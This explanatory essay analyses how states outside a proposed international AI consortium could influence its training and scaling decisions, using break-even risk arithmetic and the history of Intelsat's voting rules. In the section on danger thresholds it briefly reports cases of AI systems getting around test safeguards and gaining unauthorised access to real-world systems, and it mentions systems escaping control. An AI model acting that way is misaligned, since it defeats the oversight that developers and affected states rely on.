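# Giving non-member states a voice over an international AI consortium's scaling decisions

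## The consortium, its scaling decisions and the states left outside

An international AI consortium would be a body through which several states jointly develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, usually under a rule banning rival projects. None exists as of December 2026. Proposals for one are often called "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva whose member countries built and jointly manage very expensive scientific instruments. Members of an AI consortium would decide how powerful a system to train and when to stop. These decisions would also affect states outside the consortium, which would have no part in making them. Several remedies would give those states a voice, meaning a formal way to influence the decisions, ranging from a right to comment to a veto.

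In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage outlines a proposal for a civilian project that would pool the resources of many countries and companies. A small but growing coalition would first build highly secure chips and data centres, then speed up safety research and agree on a plan for going further. It would train systems well beyond human intelligence only after completing these steps, and then distribute reduced versions of them around the world. Brundage admits that the steps would overlap in practice and that nobody has yet worked the idea out in detail.

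*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, sets out a specific plan modelled on Intelsat, the international body that built the first global satellite communications network. The founding members would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Forethought defines as AI able to do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. Forethought published the plan as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

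### Why states might build it together

The main argument is about racing. Several companies now have similar capabilities, and one that slows down to make a system safe risks losing its place. Brundage argues that a single project far ahead of the rest could take its time, because a small rival could not catch up even by ignoring safety altogether. Forethought makes much the same case and thinks even the power to pause for a few months at a time could be very valuable at the right moment.

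A joint project would also let experts from different developers work on the same system. Brundage points out that the best security engineer in the field works for only one developer, which may not be the one with the most capable model. He compares the present arrangement to a world in which one person has to put up each building alone, without the time or skills to do it well.

The racing argument depends on the rivals stopping or falling far behind. A joint laboratory that opened alongside the existing companies would be one more competitor under the same pressure, which is why the ban matters so much to these plans. With the ban, outside states would have a single decision-maker to address instead of many. But Forethought would give full benefits only to non-members that stop training frontier models, so to receive them these states would have to give up the option of building their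 own. For most of them that is a small sacrifice, because no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

Forethought would also have the project pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to open up a decisive lead. It concedes that this would bring AGI sooner, but accepts that in exchange for more control over the process, including the ability to stop and start. AGI would also arrive sooner for non-member states, but the process would stop only if the members chose to stop it.

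### Scaling decisions and danger thresholds

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, again and again until it does well on a huge body of text and practice tasks. The cost of this is mostly arithmetic. For the first phase of training, in which the model learns to predict text, engineers often use the estimate

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Researchers call this quantity training compute. Scaling up means raising it, by running more chips for longer on a bigger model or more data. Larger runs have generally produced more capable models, but developers cannot tell in advance exactly which abilities a given run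 will bring, and that uncertainty is a large part of why anyone wants a brake.

A scaling decision is a decision to start, enlarge or continue training a more capable AI system. Continuing counts because a frontier training run can last for months, and whoever controls it can halt it at any point. A danger threshold is a level of training compute or capability at which the rules require a pause or new safeguards.

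Compute thresholds are the easier kind to apply. The developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will need before it begins, and an inspector can check the figure against the number of chips and the hours they run. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Above it, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and the developer takes on extra duties, though no duty to pause. But as methods improve, equally capable models can fall below a fixed threshold. Forethought considers a scenario in which algorithms become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. An ability that took 10²⁶ operations at the start of that year would take 10²¹ at the end, a ten-thousandth of the EU threshold.

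A capability threshold depends on what a system can do. One candidate is the ability to carry out AI research, which Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) puts first among the capabilities that an international project should limit. But testers can only measure an ability once a system has it, and by then some of the dangerous training has already happened. Someone also has to declare that the system has crossed the threshold. For AGI itself, Forethought's draft treaty would leave that judgement to an expert committee if necessary. Non-member states would depend on members for the test results unless they had their own evaluators inside the consortium.

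At a threshold, the people in charge have four main options. They can pause, or they can add safeguards, such as tighter security around the model or closer monitoring of what it does, before going on. They can also continue as before, if the rules allow it or they change the rules, or deploy the system. Under another Forethought proposal, the US would pause frontier development for one month once AI crossed certain capability thresholds, and would call other nations together to draft treaties. Forethought is unsure whether enforcement would work.

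Giving non-member states a say only over deployment, the decision that the public sees, would come late, because they would already have been exposed to the risks of training and testing. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a statement by leaders of 20 states and the European Commission, cites recent cases in which AI systems got around the safeguards on tests and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. A thief could also steal a model that its developer never meant to release.

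### Three ways of being outside

An outsider, or non-member state, is a state without ordinary membership in the consortium. How a state came to be an outsider affects what it can fairly claim and how much pressure it can apply.

Some states would decline to join. Forethought wants to encourage China to become a member, but China could plausibly refuse, since it would be joining after the founders, in a project where the US held a majority of the votes. The members could argue that a state that turns down a seat also gives up its say. That argument is reasonable if the seat carried real influence, but much weaker if the terms guaranteed that the newcomer would lose any important vote. Members also have the most reason to listen to an outside state that has its own frontier developers, because it can keep training models without them.

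Forethought's plan excludes Taiwan and China from the consortium's founding group. It leaves out Taiwan because its absence might make Chinese participation more likely, and China because Forethought presumes that the US would not accept it. Both could join later, so they are excluded only from the founding group and its privileges, but a stricter charter could bar them from membership entirely. Forethought calls its list of founders "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" and defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get meaningful international control.

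The remaining outsiders could not afford a seat on the governing board. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if present trends hold, and it would give seats to countries that provide more than 1% of the investment. If the project raised only enough capital for one such run, a seat would cost more than $10 billion, which exceeds the annual output of dozens of countries. The plan does set aside a share of equity for non-members "in good standing", those that agree not to train frontier models. Without some provision of that kind, being formally eligible to join would not help a poor state.

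How a state came to be outside the consortium makes little difference to the risks it faces. A system that escaped its developers' control could act over computer networks in every country. Criminals or hostile governments could use a stolen model against targets anywhere, and poor states probably have the fewest people to defend their hospitals and power grids. The members themselves might be a threat, and the benefits that Forethought offers to states in good standing include a commitment not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November, describes the opportunities and risks of frontier models as "inherently global".

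### Compensation and accountability

Brundage argues that superhuman AI would affect everyone and might threaten everyone, so developing it creates a negative externality by imposing risk on people who have no part in the work. In his view, those people deserve a share in the technology's benefits as compensation. He also argues that a cooperative project accountable to all of humanity should develop the most dangerous systems, rather than a company seeking profit or a government pursuing its national interest.

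The two halves of this argument support different remedies. Compensation leaves the scaling decision with the consortium's members. They could give outsiders cheap access and generous dividends and still train whatever they liked, and these payments would restrain them only if the amounts grew with the risk. Paying out of the benefits is also awkward, because a catastrophe bad enough to justify the payment could leave nothing to pay with and nobody to receive it. A state can still accept a benefit in advance for bearing a risk, as people do when they take dangerous jobs for higher wages. But unlike those workers, who can turn down the job, an outside state cannot refuse the consortium's next training run.

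That is also the better reason for wanting accountability, but Brundage argues this step less fully. He writes that the externality "suggests" it, and his definition leaves open how the project makes its decisions, large and small. Accountability to humanity could mean votes for non-member governments, published test results, or liability in court. Governments may not be the right claimants, since the people at risk include many whose rulers do not represent them. The argument establishes that outsiders have a claim, but not how much weight their losses should carry against the members' gains, or who should decide that.

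### What exists in December 2026

The arrangements now in force are narrow, involving one government and a handful of companies. The White House has an accord with leading AI companies, which a Semafor report in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls "nonbinding". On 3 December, the White House AI task force met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to set dates for carrying it out. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, gives the main deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to have its own staff and an outside auditor overseeing the safety of its models, and by 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for internal controls.

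The US and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for incidents. The dialogue is meant for exchanging views on risks and benefits, according to the Chinese account in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Ben Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Third countries have no formal part in the arrangement. The economist Alicia García Herrero (2026) wrote in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* that the rest of the world, Europe included, is not in the conversation.

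Other governments have asked for more. The leaders who signed the September call want UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. This would at least include outside states in discussions at the right moment, but a power to convene states is much weaker than a power to stop a training run. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed the US, China, the UK, Japan and India among the powers that had not signed by 22 September. The UK and Japan did sign the Paris Declaration in November, but the US and China did not. In it, developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training, and policymakers recognise a need for clear legal responsibility where large-scale harm crosses borders. The UN has a scientific panel and a dialogue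 on AI, but no authority over training runs.

The nearest thing to a joint project is the European Future AI Initiative, which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched on 2 December. They will combine public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the laboratory will work on frontier models and should open in the second quarter of 2027 with initial funding of just over €1 billion. Its founders want to rely less on American and Chinese providers, so they are adding a developer rather than merging existing ones. Forethought's estimate of the cost of a single frontier training run at the end of the decade is several hundred times the laboratory's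 initial funding.

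## How to tell whether a voice would change the decision

A voice protects non-member states only if it sometimes changes a scaling decision. Testing this requires comparing the decision members would make for themselves with the one they would make if they also counted non-members' losses. If the two are the same, giving non-members a voice would not change the decision.

### Break-even risk

Suppose that the consortium has reached a danger threshold and has to decide whether to continue training. Continuing would bring the members a gain, B_m, and add some probability p of a catastrophe in which they would lose L_m. (L_m measures the whole distance from success to catastrophe, so it includes the gain that they would forfeit.) If the members consider only themselves, continuing is worthwhile on average as long as

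B_m − p × L_m > 0

which holds when p is below B_m/L_m. Outsiders have their own possible gain, B_o, and loss, L_o. The outsider weight, w, is how much a unit of gain or loss to outsiders counts in the decision, from 0 if the members ignore it to 1 if they treat it as their own. Including outsiders gives the break-even risk:

p* = (B_m + w × B_o) / (L_m + w × L_o)

The consortium continues while the added risk is below p* and stops if it is above.

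In an invented example, B_m is 10 and L_m is 200, in any unit that can measure both money and lives, while B_o is 2 and L_o is 800. Outsiders lose more than members because there are more of them, and gain less because the members own the system. If w is 0, the break-even risk is 10/200, or 5%. If w is 0.1, it is 10.2/280, or about 3.6%. If w is 1, it is 12/1,000, or 1.2%.

With these numbers, a voice can matter only for training runs whose risk lies between 1.2% and 5%. The members would approve a run with a 0.5% risk even if they cared about outsiders as much as about themselves, and they would refuse one with an 8% risk out of self-interest alone. At 3%, they would go ahead if they gave outsiders no weight, but would stop if they gave them a weight of about 0.18 or more. So outsiders can gain a good deal of protection without equal weight, at least when they have this much more to lose.

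Letting non-member states decide alone would also give one side too much influence. Their break-even risk would be 2/800, or 0.25%, so they would refuse the run with a 0.5% risk, which equal weighting would allow.

### When counting outsiders makes no difference

Now suppose the consortium promises outsiders a large share of the proceeds, and B_o rises from 2 to 40. With w at 1, the break-even risk is 50/1,000, or 5% again. With w at 0.1, it is 14/280, also 5%. The members would make the same decision whatever weight outsiders had.

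The reason is easier to see with the formula in another form:

p* = [L_m × (B_m/L_m) + w × L_o × (B_o/L_o)] / (L_m + w × L_o)

B_m/L_m is the break-even risk for members alone, and B_o/L_o is the break-even risk for outsiders. The break-even risk for everyone together is an average of the two, so it lies between them. Counting outsiders therefore lowers p* only if B_o/L_o is smaller than B_m/L_m. Here the ratios are equal (40/800 and 10/200), so p* doesn't change. If outsiders stood to gain more, counting them would lead the consortium to accept more risk.

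| Outsider weight | Break-even risk if B_o = 2 | If B_o = 40 | If B_o = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 3.6% | 5% | 6.4% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 5% | 9% |

The compensation Brundage has in mind, a share in the technology's benefits, can therefore work against restraint. This need not be irrational or unfair, since a country where many people die of treatable diseases may well accept a larger risk in return for better medicine. But a designer who gives outsiders votes to encourage caution should avoid tying their income to the next training run. Payments that arrive whether or not the run goes ahead leave B_o unchanged, whereas an equity stake, such as the one Forethought would set aside for non-members in good standing, raises B_o if more powerful systems earn more.

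### Where the model fails

The formula needs a value for p, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate it. Disagreement about the probability can easily matter more than the outsider weight. If the members' safety team puts the risk of a run at 1% and outsiders' experts put it at 4%, the members will continue even if they give outsiders full weight, because 1% is below the 1.2% threshold. Members who want to continue also have a reason to believe the lower figure. Giving outsiders more votes might still let them outvote those members, but a better remedy would be to give them a role in producing the estimate.

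Here, p is the risk that continuing adds, compared with what would happen otherwise. A pause avoids very little of that risk if the same run later goes ahead with no better safeguards, or if a rival trains the same system in the meantime.

A second difficulty is that some losses are so large that members would stop for their own sake. If the gains stay the same but L_m rises to 20,000 and L_o to 80,000, to represent something close to human extinction, members acting selfishly would stop at a risk of 0.05%, and equal weighting would lower the limit to 0.012%. No one can estimate the risk of a training run precisely enough to tell these limits apart. If most of the danger is extinction, outsiders would probably do more good by convincing members that the risk is real than by asking them to give outsiders' interests more weight. A voice is more useful where the harm would fall unevenly, as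 when thieves use a stolen model against poorly defended hospitals, or when members use their systems against other countries.

Even for extinction, though, this assumes that the officials in charge give full weight to what their own citizens would lose. They may not if success would bring them credit within a few years and they think catastrophe is remote. In that case, outsiders' votes could also protect the members' own populations.

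### How much weight outsiders can claim

The arithmetic does not determine w. In *Addressing Problems of Disregard in Global Regulatory Governance*, the legal scholar Richard Stewart (2014) starts from an ideal of equal regard for everyone with a relevant stake, which would set w at 1. He calls the failure to meet this ideal "disregard". The term covers decisions that do people unjustified harm because their interests got too little consideration, and the procedures behind those decisions, such as never collecting information about the effects on them. He attributes much of it to tunnel vision, in which officials with a narrow mission have little incentive to find out how they affect anyone who does not help them achieve it. An organisation whose mission was to build AGI first would be very prone to this.

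Stewart's minimum standard requires decision-makers to have information about the effects of their options, weigh the benefits and burdens, and justify any harm under the relevant norms. He concedes that this almost never dictates a single outcome, so a consortium could meet the standard and still approve the run with a 3% risk. He also sets aside the disregard of weaker states, which he thinks raises significantly different issues, so applying his ideas to governments takes them beyond the cases he covers.

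The work of international lawyer Eyal Benvenisti implies a somewhat lower weight. In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, Benvenisti (2013) compares the world to a crowded high-rise that none of its two hundred families can leave. He argues that governments are trustees for everyone their policies may affect, though they may have good reasons to put their own citizens first. His summary of the article for an online *AJIL Symposium* (2013) says that states must at least take foreigners' interests into account, give them a voice, and accommodate them where the state loses nothing by doing so. This duty to accommodate gives foreigners' interests a weight barely above zero, enough to break a tie between two options but not to make the members give up a gain of 10. But Benvenisti adds that states may have to accept losses in cases of catastrophe. He does not say how large, which an AI consortium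 would need to know.

The International Court of Justice used similar language in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, which refers to "trustees of humanity" when discussing fairness between generations. Benvenisti (2026) argues in *Trustees of Humanity* that the opinion supports his theory in several respects. But advisory opinions do not bind states, and this one concerned greenhouse gases, not AI.

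However much weight non-member states' views should have, they must have that weight in the scaling decision itself. Six questions cover the main ways a design can fail to ensure this.

### Who has standing?

According to the all-affected principle, everyone a decision affects should have standing, meaning the right to take part in making it. Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, defends a broad version that includes everyone the decision might affect. The main objection, which Goodin himself recognised, is that almost everyone would get a vote on almost everything. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, point out that anyone who buys petrol could claim a place in the deliberations of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries. According to *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, Goodin's version is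 the only coherent one, but it cannot settle who belongs to the group that decides, which was the principle's purpose.

The objection is weaker here than in general. Scaling past a danger threshold is a single kind of decision that would come up rarely, and its worst outcomes could reach everyone. Stewart would also screen out trivial effects, and he calls the moral claim to regard "overwhelming" when a decision seriously harms particular groups or individuals. He does not think serious harm is always enough, however. The World Trade Organization can legitimately ignore the firms that free trade ruins, because its whole purpose is to promote competition. An AI consortium would struggle to justify ignoring the victims of a catastrophe abroad on similar grounds.

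A narrower rule would give a say only to the people whom a decision binds. Goodin notes in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that even this rule would extend the vote well beyond national borders, because states now apply some of their laws, such as those on terrorism, to foreigners anywhere in the world. For an AI consortium, the narrower rule would favour states that had accepted limits on their own training and leave out those that only lived with the risk. That seems the wrong rule if the purpose is to take that risk into account.

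Neither rule settles who should speak for the people with standing. One vote per state would give Tuvalu the same influence as India.

### What do they learn?

Outsiders cannot argue that a run is too dangerous if they hear about it only in general terms. They would need to know its planned size, the results of safety tests, and the members' estimate of the risk and the reasoning behind it. They would also need to know what alternatives the members had considered, since p depends on how the run compares with them.

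Grant and Keohane hold that accountability requires standards, information and sanctions, and in 2005 they thought information might be the easiest of these to achieve. They were thinking of bodies such as the World Bank, which could publish documents online at almost no cost. Sharing information is harder for a laboratory that has to guard its models against theft. Brundage argues that the model's parameters must stay secret, but that the project as a whole should not be overly secretive. He wants strong protection for whistleblowers, so that staff would quickly expose a false statement by their leaders. Outsiders could then see the evidence about a model without getting the model itself, although some test results, such as a working method for making a pathogen, would also be dangerous to share.

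### Is it early enough?

Grant and Keohane distinguish accountability, which always operates after the fact, from checks and balances, which prevent an action unless different institutions agree to it. In the US constitution, impeachment is a form of accountability and the president's veto is a check. The prospect of punishment can still deter people, but it would be a weak deterrent here. Leaders have no reason to fear a court if they expect a catastrophe to destroy them too, and they may not fear one if they expect success to make them the most powerful people in the world.

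Punishment is unreliable even for smaller disasters. Stewart cites the cholera that UN peacekeepers brought to Haiti through poor sanitation. When he wrote, it had killed eight thousand people, and the UN had refused to compensate the victims and had shown no serious interest in setting up a permanent system for such claims.

Timing within a training run also matters, because an objection that would have succeeded before the run began could fail some months later on the same evidence. Suppose the members' gain of 10 is what remains after they pay 20 for a system worth 30 to them. Halfway through the run they have only 10 left to pay, so finishing it would bring them 20, and their break-even risk doubles from 5% to 10%. With full weight for outsiders, it rises from 1.2% to 2.2%.

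### Can they change the result?

A vote is the most direct way to give outsiders a voice, but a share of the votes can still leave them with no influence. Suppose outsiders hold 40 of a council's 100 votes and a simple majority decides. If the members holding the other 60 always vote together, outsiders are never pivotal, meaning they can't change the outcome by changing their votes. But if the members split 35 to 25, outsiders who vote together can decide the outcome. Outsiders' influence therefore depends as much on how the members are likely to divide as on the vote shares in the charter.

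Equal votes may not bring equal influence either. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, gave richer and poorer countries separate groups with equal voting weight, but Stewart reports Klaus Dingwerth's finding that its standards still favoured the richer ones. Stewart also doubts that powerful members will often share their votes, and adds that outside representatives can make an organisation slower and less effective. In an AI consortium, slowing decisions would sometimes be a reason to include them.

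A second route is accountability, which by Stewart's strict definition requires that someone identifiable can demand an explanation and impose a penalty or obtain a remedy. Members and funders control most ways of doing this. In bodies that governments run, outsiders must rely mainly on legal review by a court or a special panel. This has occasionally worked, as when European courts refused to enforce UN Security Council sanctions against people who had had no chance to defend themselves. But those sanctions relied on many countries to carry them out, and a consortium could train a model in its own data centres without that help.

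Stewart's remaining category covers softer measures, including published information, the right to comment, and a duty to give reasons. He thinks these can have real influence in combination. Their influence depends heavily on who uses them. When the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, invited comments on its proposals, most came from academics and large industry groups. Comments can raise w if they persuade the members, who remain free to reject them.

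### Would they use the power for caution?

The condition on B_o/L_o applies to whoever casts the vote, and a government's gains and losses may differ from its people's. Ministers might receive a dividend during their term in office, while the risk fell on everyone and lasted much longer. We need evidence to know what governments have wanted in comparable situations, but their incentives alone don't guarantee restraint.

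Joining can also change what people want. Goodin recalls Britain's 1832 electoral reform, when a radical newspaper expected the newly enfranchised middle classes to help others win the vote. Many of them instead began to defend the institutions they had once attacked. Outsiders who gained seats and a share of the profits might change in the same way. Grant and Keohane see a similar danger in informal networks of officials, which they think are more likely to collude against everyone else when their interests are too similar. This is a reason to choose at least some representatives who would gain little from faster scaling.

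### Can the consortium evade it?

A right to vote on scaling decisions covers only what the charter defines as a scaling decision. Members could avoid a vote by splitting a large training run into smaller ones below the compute threshold, improving a finished model by methods the rules leave out, moving the work to a national laboratory, declaring an emergency, or amending the charter. Outsiders who could block a training run but not a change to how the charter defines one would have very little power. Stewart thinks established public procedures constrain an organisation until it changes them by regular means, so a slow, visible amendment process would give outsiders some protection.

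A voice would not restrain a powerful member that was willing to leave. Grant and Keohane give the example of the 2003 Iraq war, when France, Germany and Russia tried to restrain the United States by denying that an attack would be legitimate. The United States had the forces and domestic support it needed, and attacked anyway. A consortium member with its own chips and engineers would be in much the same position, unless outsiders controlled something it needed. Taiwan, which Forethought leaves out of its founding group, might have that control because it manufactures a large share of the world's most advanced chips.

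## Votes for small users: what Intelsat's assembly could and could not do

Intelsat, the satellite body on which Forethought modelled its AGI project, gave every member state one vote in an assembly, however little it had invested. A separate board controlled the design and construction of the satellites. Votes on the board were weighted by use of the system, so the heaviest users had most of them. The treaties are precise enough to show what small members had the formal power to block. Their influence in practice is harder to judge, partly because Intelsat took most of its early decisions unanimously.

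### The interim rules of 1964

According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US wanted a global satellite system quickly, to compete with the Soviet Union for influence in developing countries. It negotiated with European governments, Canada, Japan and Australia, but kept the UN and developing countries out of the talks, partly because it expected them to ask for one vote per nation. The governments signed an interim agreement in August 1964 and promised to negotiate a permanent one later.

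COMSAT, a company set up under a 1962 American law, managed the system for a committee of the investors. Each investor's votes equalled its quota, the percentage of the costs it paid. The annex to the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) gives the US 61%, the UK 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, and Vatican City 0.05%. (Forethought puts the American share at 60.1%, but the 19 quotas add up to 100% only with 61%.) States that joined later could start with no more than 17% between them, and the founders' quotas shrank proportionally to make room. New members could therefore reduce the American quota only to 50.6% (61% × 0.83).

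Ordinary questions needed only a simple majority, so the US, with 61% of the votes under the original quotas, could decide them alone. For fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's own by at least 12.5 points, which meant a total of 73.5%. The US could still block these decisions, because the other members together held only 39%, but it needed 12.5 points from them to pass one. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them, so the US needed some European votes.

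For certain decisions about the first satellites, this protection lasted only sixty days. After that, the margin fell to 8.5 points, exactly the combined vote of Canada, Australia and Japan. The fifteen European signatories held 30.5% in total. By voting together they could delay such a decision for two months, but they could not defeat it if those three countries voted with the US.

Votes for newcomers would not necessarily have restrained the US either. If they had taken up all of their 17% and had seats on the committee, the US could have reached the 12.5-point margin with their support alone and ignored the Europeans. In fact several small investors had no seat, because a seat required a quota of 1.5%, held alone or combined with other investors.

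### Bargaining over a permanent charter

The American proposal of October 1967, in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*, included an annual assembly to give these unrepresented members a chance to take part. The assembly would have received reports, discussed how the system was running and made recommendations. It could also have rejected a change of manager. But its decisions would have needed support from a majority of members who together held two-thirds of the investment, so a few large investors could have blocked any resolution. No member could have cast more than 50% of the votes on the governing body.

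When the negotiating conference opened in Washington in February 1969, Intelsat had 67 members. The papers of the *Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements for the International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium* (1969) include a Swiss statement that about half the countries in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, had not found it possible to join Intelsat. Canada wanted policy to take equitable account of the aspirations of all the members. Malaysia asked the conference to reject regional systems altogether, because it feared that a few rich countries would launch them and take the profitable traffic, leaving poor countries to bear the cost of the global system.

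The result was the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), which came into force in February 1973. It was better for small states than the American draft because the assembly could pass resolutions even if the large investors objected, and the limit on the largest vote fell to 40%. It is unclear how much of this the small states won for themselves. Forethought traces the compromise to a proposal by Japan and Australia, and European governments had always expected to bargain from a stronger position once the American technical lead shrank. Malaysia lost its argument, because the agreement allowed members to set up separate systems after consulting Intelsat.

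### What equal votes could stop

Only states that had joined Intelsat could sit in its Assembly of Parties, where each had one vote. The Assembly normally met every two years. Substantive decisions needed the support of two-thirds of the states present and voting.

On general policy and long-term objectives, the Assembly could only make recommendations. The Board of Governors had to give these proper consideration and explain in its reports what it had done about them and why (Article X(b)). If every small member had voted to pause the satellite programme, the Board would have had to give them a reasoned reply, but they could not have held up the work while they waited. Under Article VI(b), no organ could "alter, nullify, delay or in any other manner interfere with" another's powers, unless the agreements specifically provided otherwise.

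The agreements made a few exceptions. For example, Intelsat needed the Assembly's authorisation to offer specialised services, such as direct broadcasting to the public, radio navigation and weather observation. If a service required new satellites or costly changes to existing ones, Intelsat had to get authorisation before procurement began. The Board also had to give the Assembly detailed advice on the estimated cost, benefits, technical problems and probable effects on other services. Because authorisation needed a two-thirds majority, slightly more than a third of the states present could refuse it, even if they owned almost none of the system.

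This part of the charter most resembles a brake on scaling. An AI consortium could likewise bar training past a danger threshold until an assembly had seen the evidence and agreed. But the Intelsat Assembly could also grant authorisation through general rules instead of case by case. If an AI assembly approved a whole class of training runs in advance, it would lose its chance to examine a dangerous run in that class.

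Small investors also had a check on the size of the system. The signatories, which held the investment shares, were either governments or telecommunications entities the governments had chosen. Each had one vote in the Meeting of Signatories. A companion treaty, the Operating Agreement, limited Intelsat's net capital and outstanding contracts to $500 million. The Board could raise this limit by 10% on its own, but a larger increase needed the support of two-thirds of the signatories voting. Slightly more than a third of those voting could therefore have blocked an increase beyond $550 million.

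The limit applied only to capital that Intelsat had not yet repaid, so as revenue repaid investors, the Board could build more satellites without exceeding it. A limit on the total computing power used for training would be harder to escape this way, because later income would not reduce the amount already used.

### How the Board voted

The Board made most of the decisions that mattered to engineers, as it was responsible for design, development, construction and operation. It had about twenty governors, each representing a large investor or a group of smaller ones whose combined share was big enough. Up to five more could represent regional groups of at least five signatories, however little they had invested. *INTELSAT* (Wear, 1995), an account by the organisation's general counsel, gives the maximum as 27 governors.

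A governor's votes depended mainly on how much international traffic the investors it represented sent through the satellites. Any votes above 40% of the total were divided equally among the other governors. The Board was supposed to seek unanimity, but if that failed, a substantive proposal could pass with the support of either at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, whatever share they held.

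Suppose a board has 24 governors. Governor A has 40% of the votes, B has 11%, and C and D have 8% each. The other twenty share the remaining 33% equally.

| Governors in favour | Number | Share of votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 4 | 67% | Passes on votes |
| Everyone except A | 23 | 60% | Passes on numbers |
| Everyone except A and two small governors | 21 | 57% | Passes on numbers |
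| Everyone except A and three small governors | 20 | 55% | Fails |
| B and all the small governors | 21 | 44% | Passes on numbers |
| All the small governors alone | 20 | 33% | Fails |

A cannot veto a proposal alone. It can always keep the others from reaching two-thirds of the votes, but they can still pass the proposal by headcount unless at least three other governors refuse to support it. A could probably find three allies among the twenty small governors, perhaps by offering them something unrelated to satellites.

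If the four largest governors agree, the twenty small ones cannot stop them, even by voting together. The small governors can decide the outcome when the large ones divide. If C joins them in opposing a proposal, A, B and D have only 59% of the votes and three governors, and the proposal fails.

Applied to a scaling decision, the rule that lets 21 governors overrule the largest would prevent one powerful member from vetoing a pause that nearly everyone else wanted. But if that member were the one that had found a serious danger, the others could outvote it and continue scaling.

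### Cheap entry, equal prices and a right to complain

Intelsat dealt with states outside the organisation mainly by making it easy to join. Any member of the ITU could join, and the minimum investment share was 0.05%, even for a country that did not use the satellites. With capital at the original $500 million ceiling, that came to $250,000. By 1995, according to Wear, signatories were usually earning at least 14% on their investment. The American draft had suggested a minimum share half as large, partly for states that wanted a voice in the system's development before they could use it.

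The register of parties in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) includes Monaco, Liechtenstein and Vatican City, very small states that each had the same vote in the Assembly as the US. It also lists the withdrawal of Taiwan's government, as the Republic of China, in December 1976 and the accession of China eight months later. Although membership was formally open to every state, the two had not been members at the same time.

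A country could use Intelsat's satellites without joining. By 1995 Intelsat had 136 signatories but served more than 200 countries, territories and dependencies. Wear explains that a non-member government could choose a telecommunications body to buy capacity, but that body could not hold an investment share. All users paid the same rate for the same type of service. Users who were not signatories could complain to the Meeting of Signatories, but only through the Board, even when the complaint was about the Board itself. The Meeting could only express its views on the complaint.

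These arrangements suited customers who mainly cared about price and access. The equal-price rule protected them even without a vote, because a large member could not give itself a discount. Similar arrangements would not reduce the risk to a state threatened by a training run.

### Rivals and the end of the treaty organisation

The 1971 agreement required members to consult the Assembly, and give it all the relevant information, before establishing an international public telecommunications system separate from Intelsat's. The Assembly then had six months to consider whether the new system would interfere with Intelsat's satellites or do the organisation significant economic harm. Its findings were only recommendations, so a member could go ahead even if the Assembly found its plans harmful. For purely domestic systems, members only had to consult the Board, and only about technical compatibility.

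Intelsat kept a near-monopoly of international satellite communications for more than a decade. The Soviet Union launched a competitor, Intersputnik, in 1971. Its *Establishment Agreement* describes it as "an open international organization", but it remained small. More serious competition came from Intelsat's own members. Forethought recounts that they had domestic systems in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s, as Malaysia had feared. By June 1995 other operators had registered 124 orbital positions with the ITU, compared with Intelsat's 19, and the American regulator was considering letting more than thirty domestic satellites also carry international traffic.

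Undersea fibre-optic cables took much of the telephone business. The consultation procedure covered only separate satellite facilities, so cable operators did not have to go through it. AI rules that covered only large training runs would leave a similar gap.

Competition also put strain on the equal-price rule, which had protected small users. To keep customers in rich countries, Intelsat had to cut its prices there, and the rule forced it to make the same cuts in poor countries, where it could otherwise have charged much more. Forethought gives this as one reason why developed countries, which bore the cost and could use other providers, stopped supporting the organisation.

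The Assembly took part in deciding what to do next by setting up a working party on restructuring, which by 1995 favoured transferring business to a commercial subsidiary. Under one version of this plan, Intelsat would have kept a "golden share" that let it effectively veto specified activities of the subsidiary. Members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

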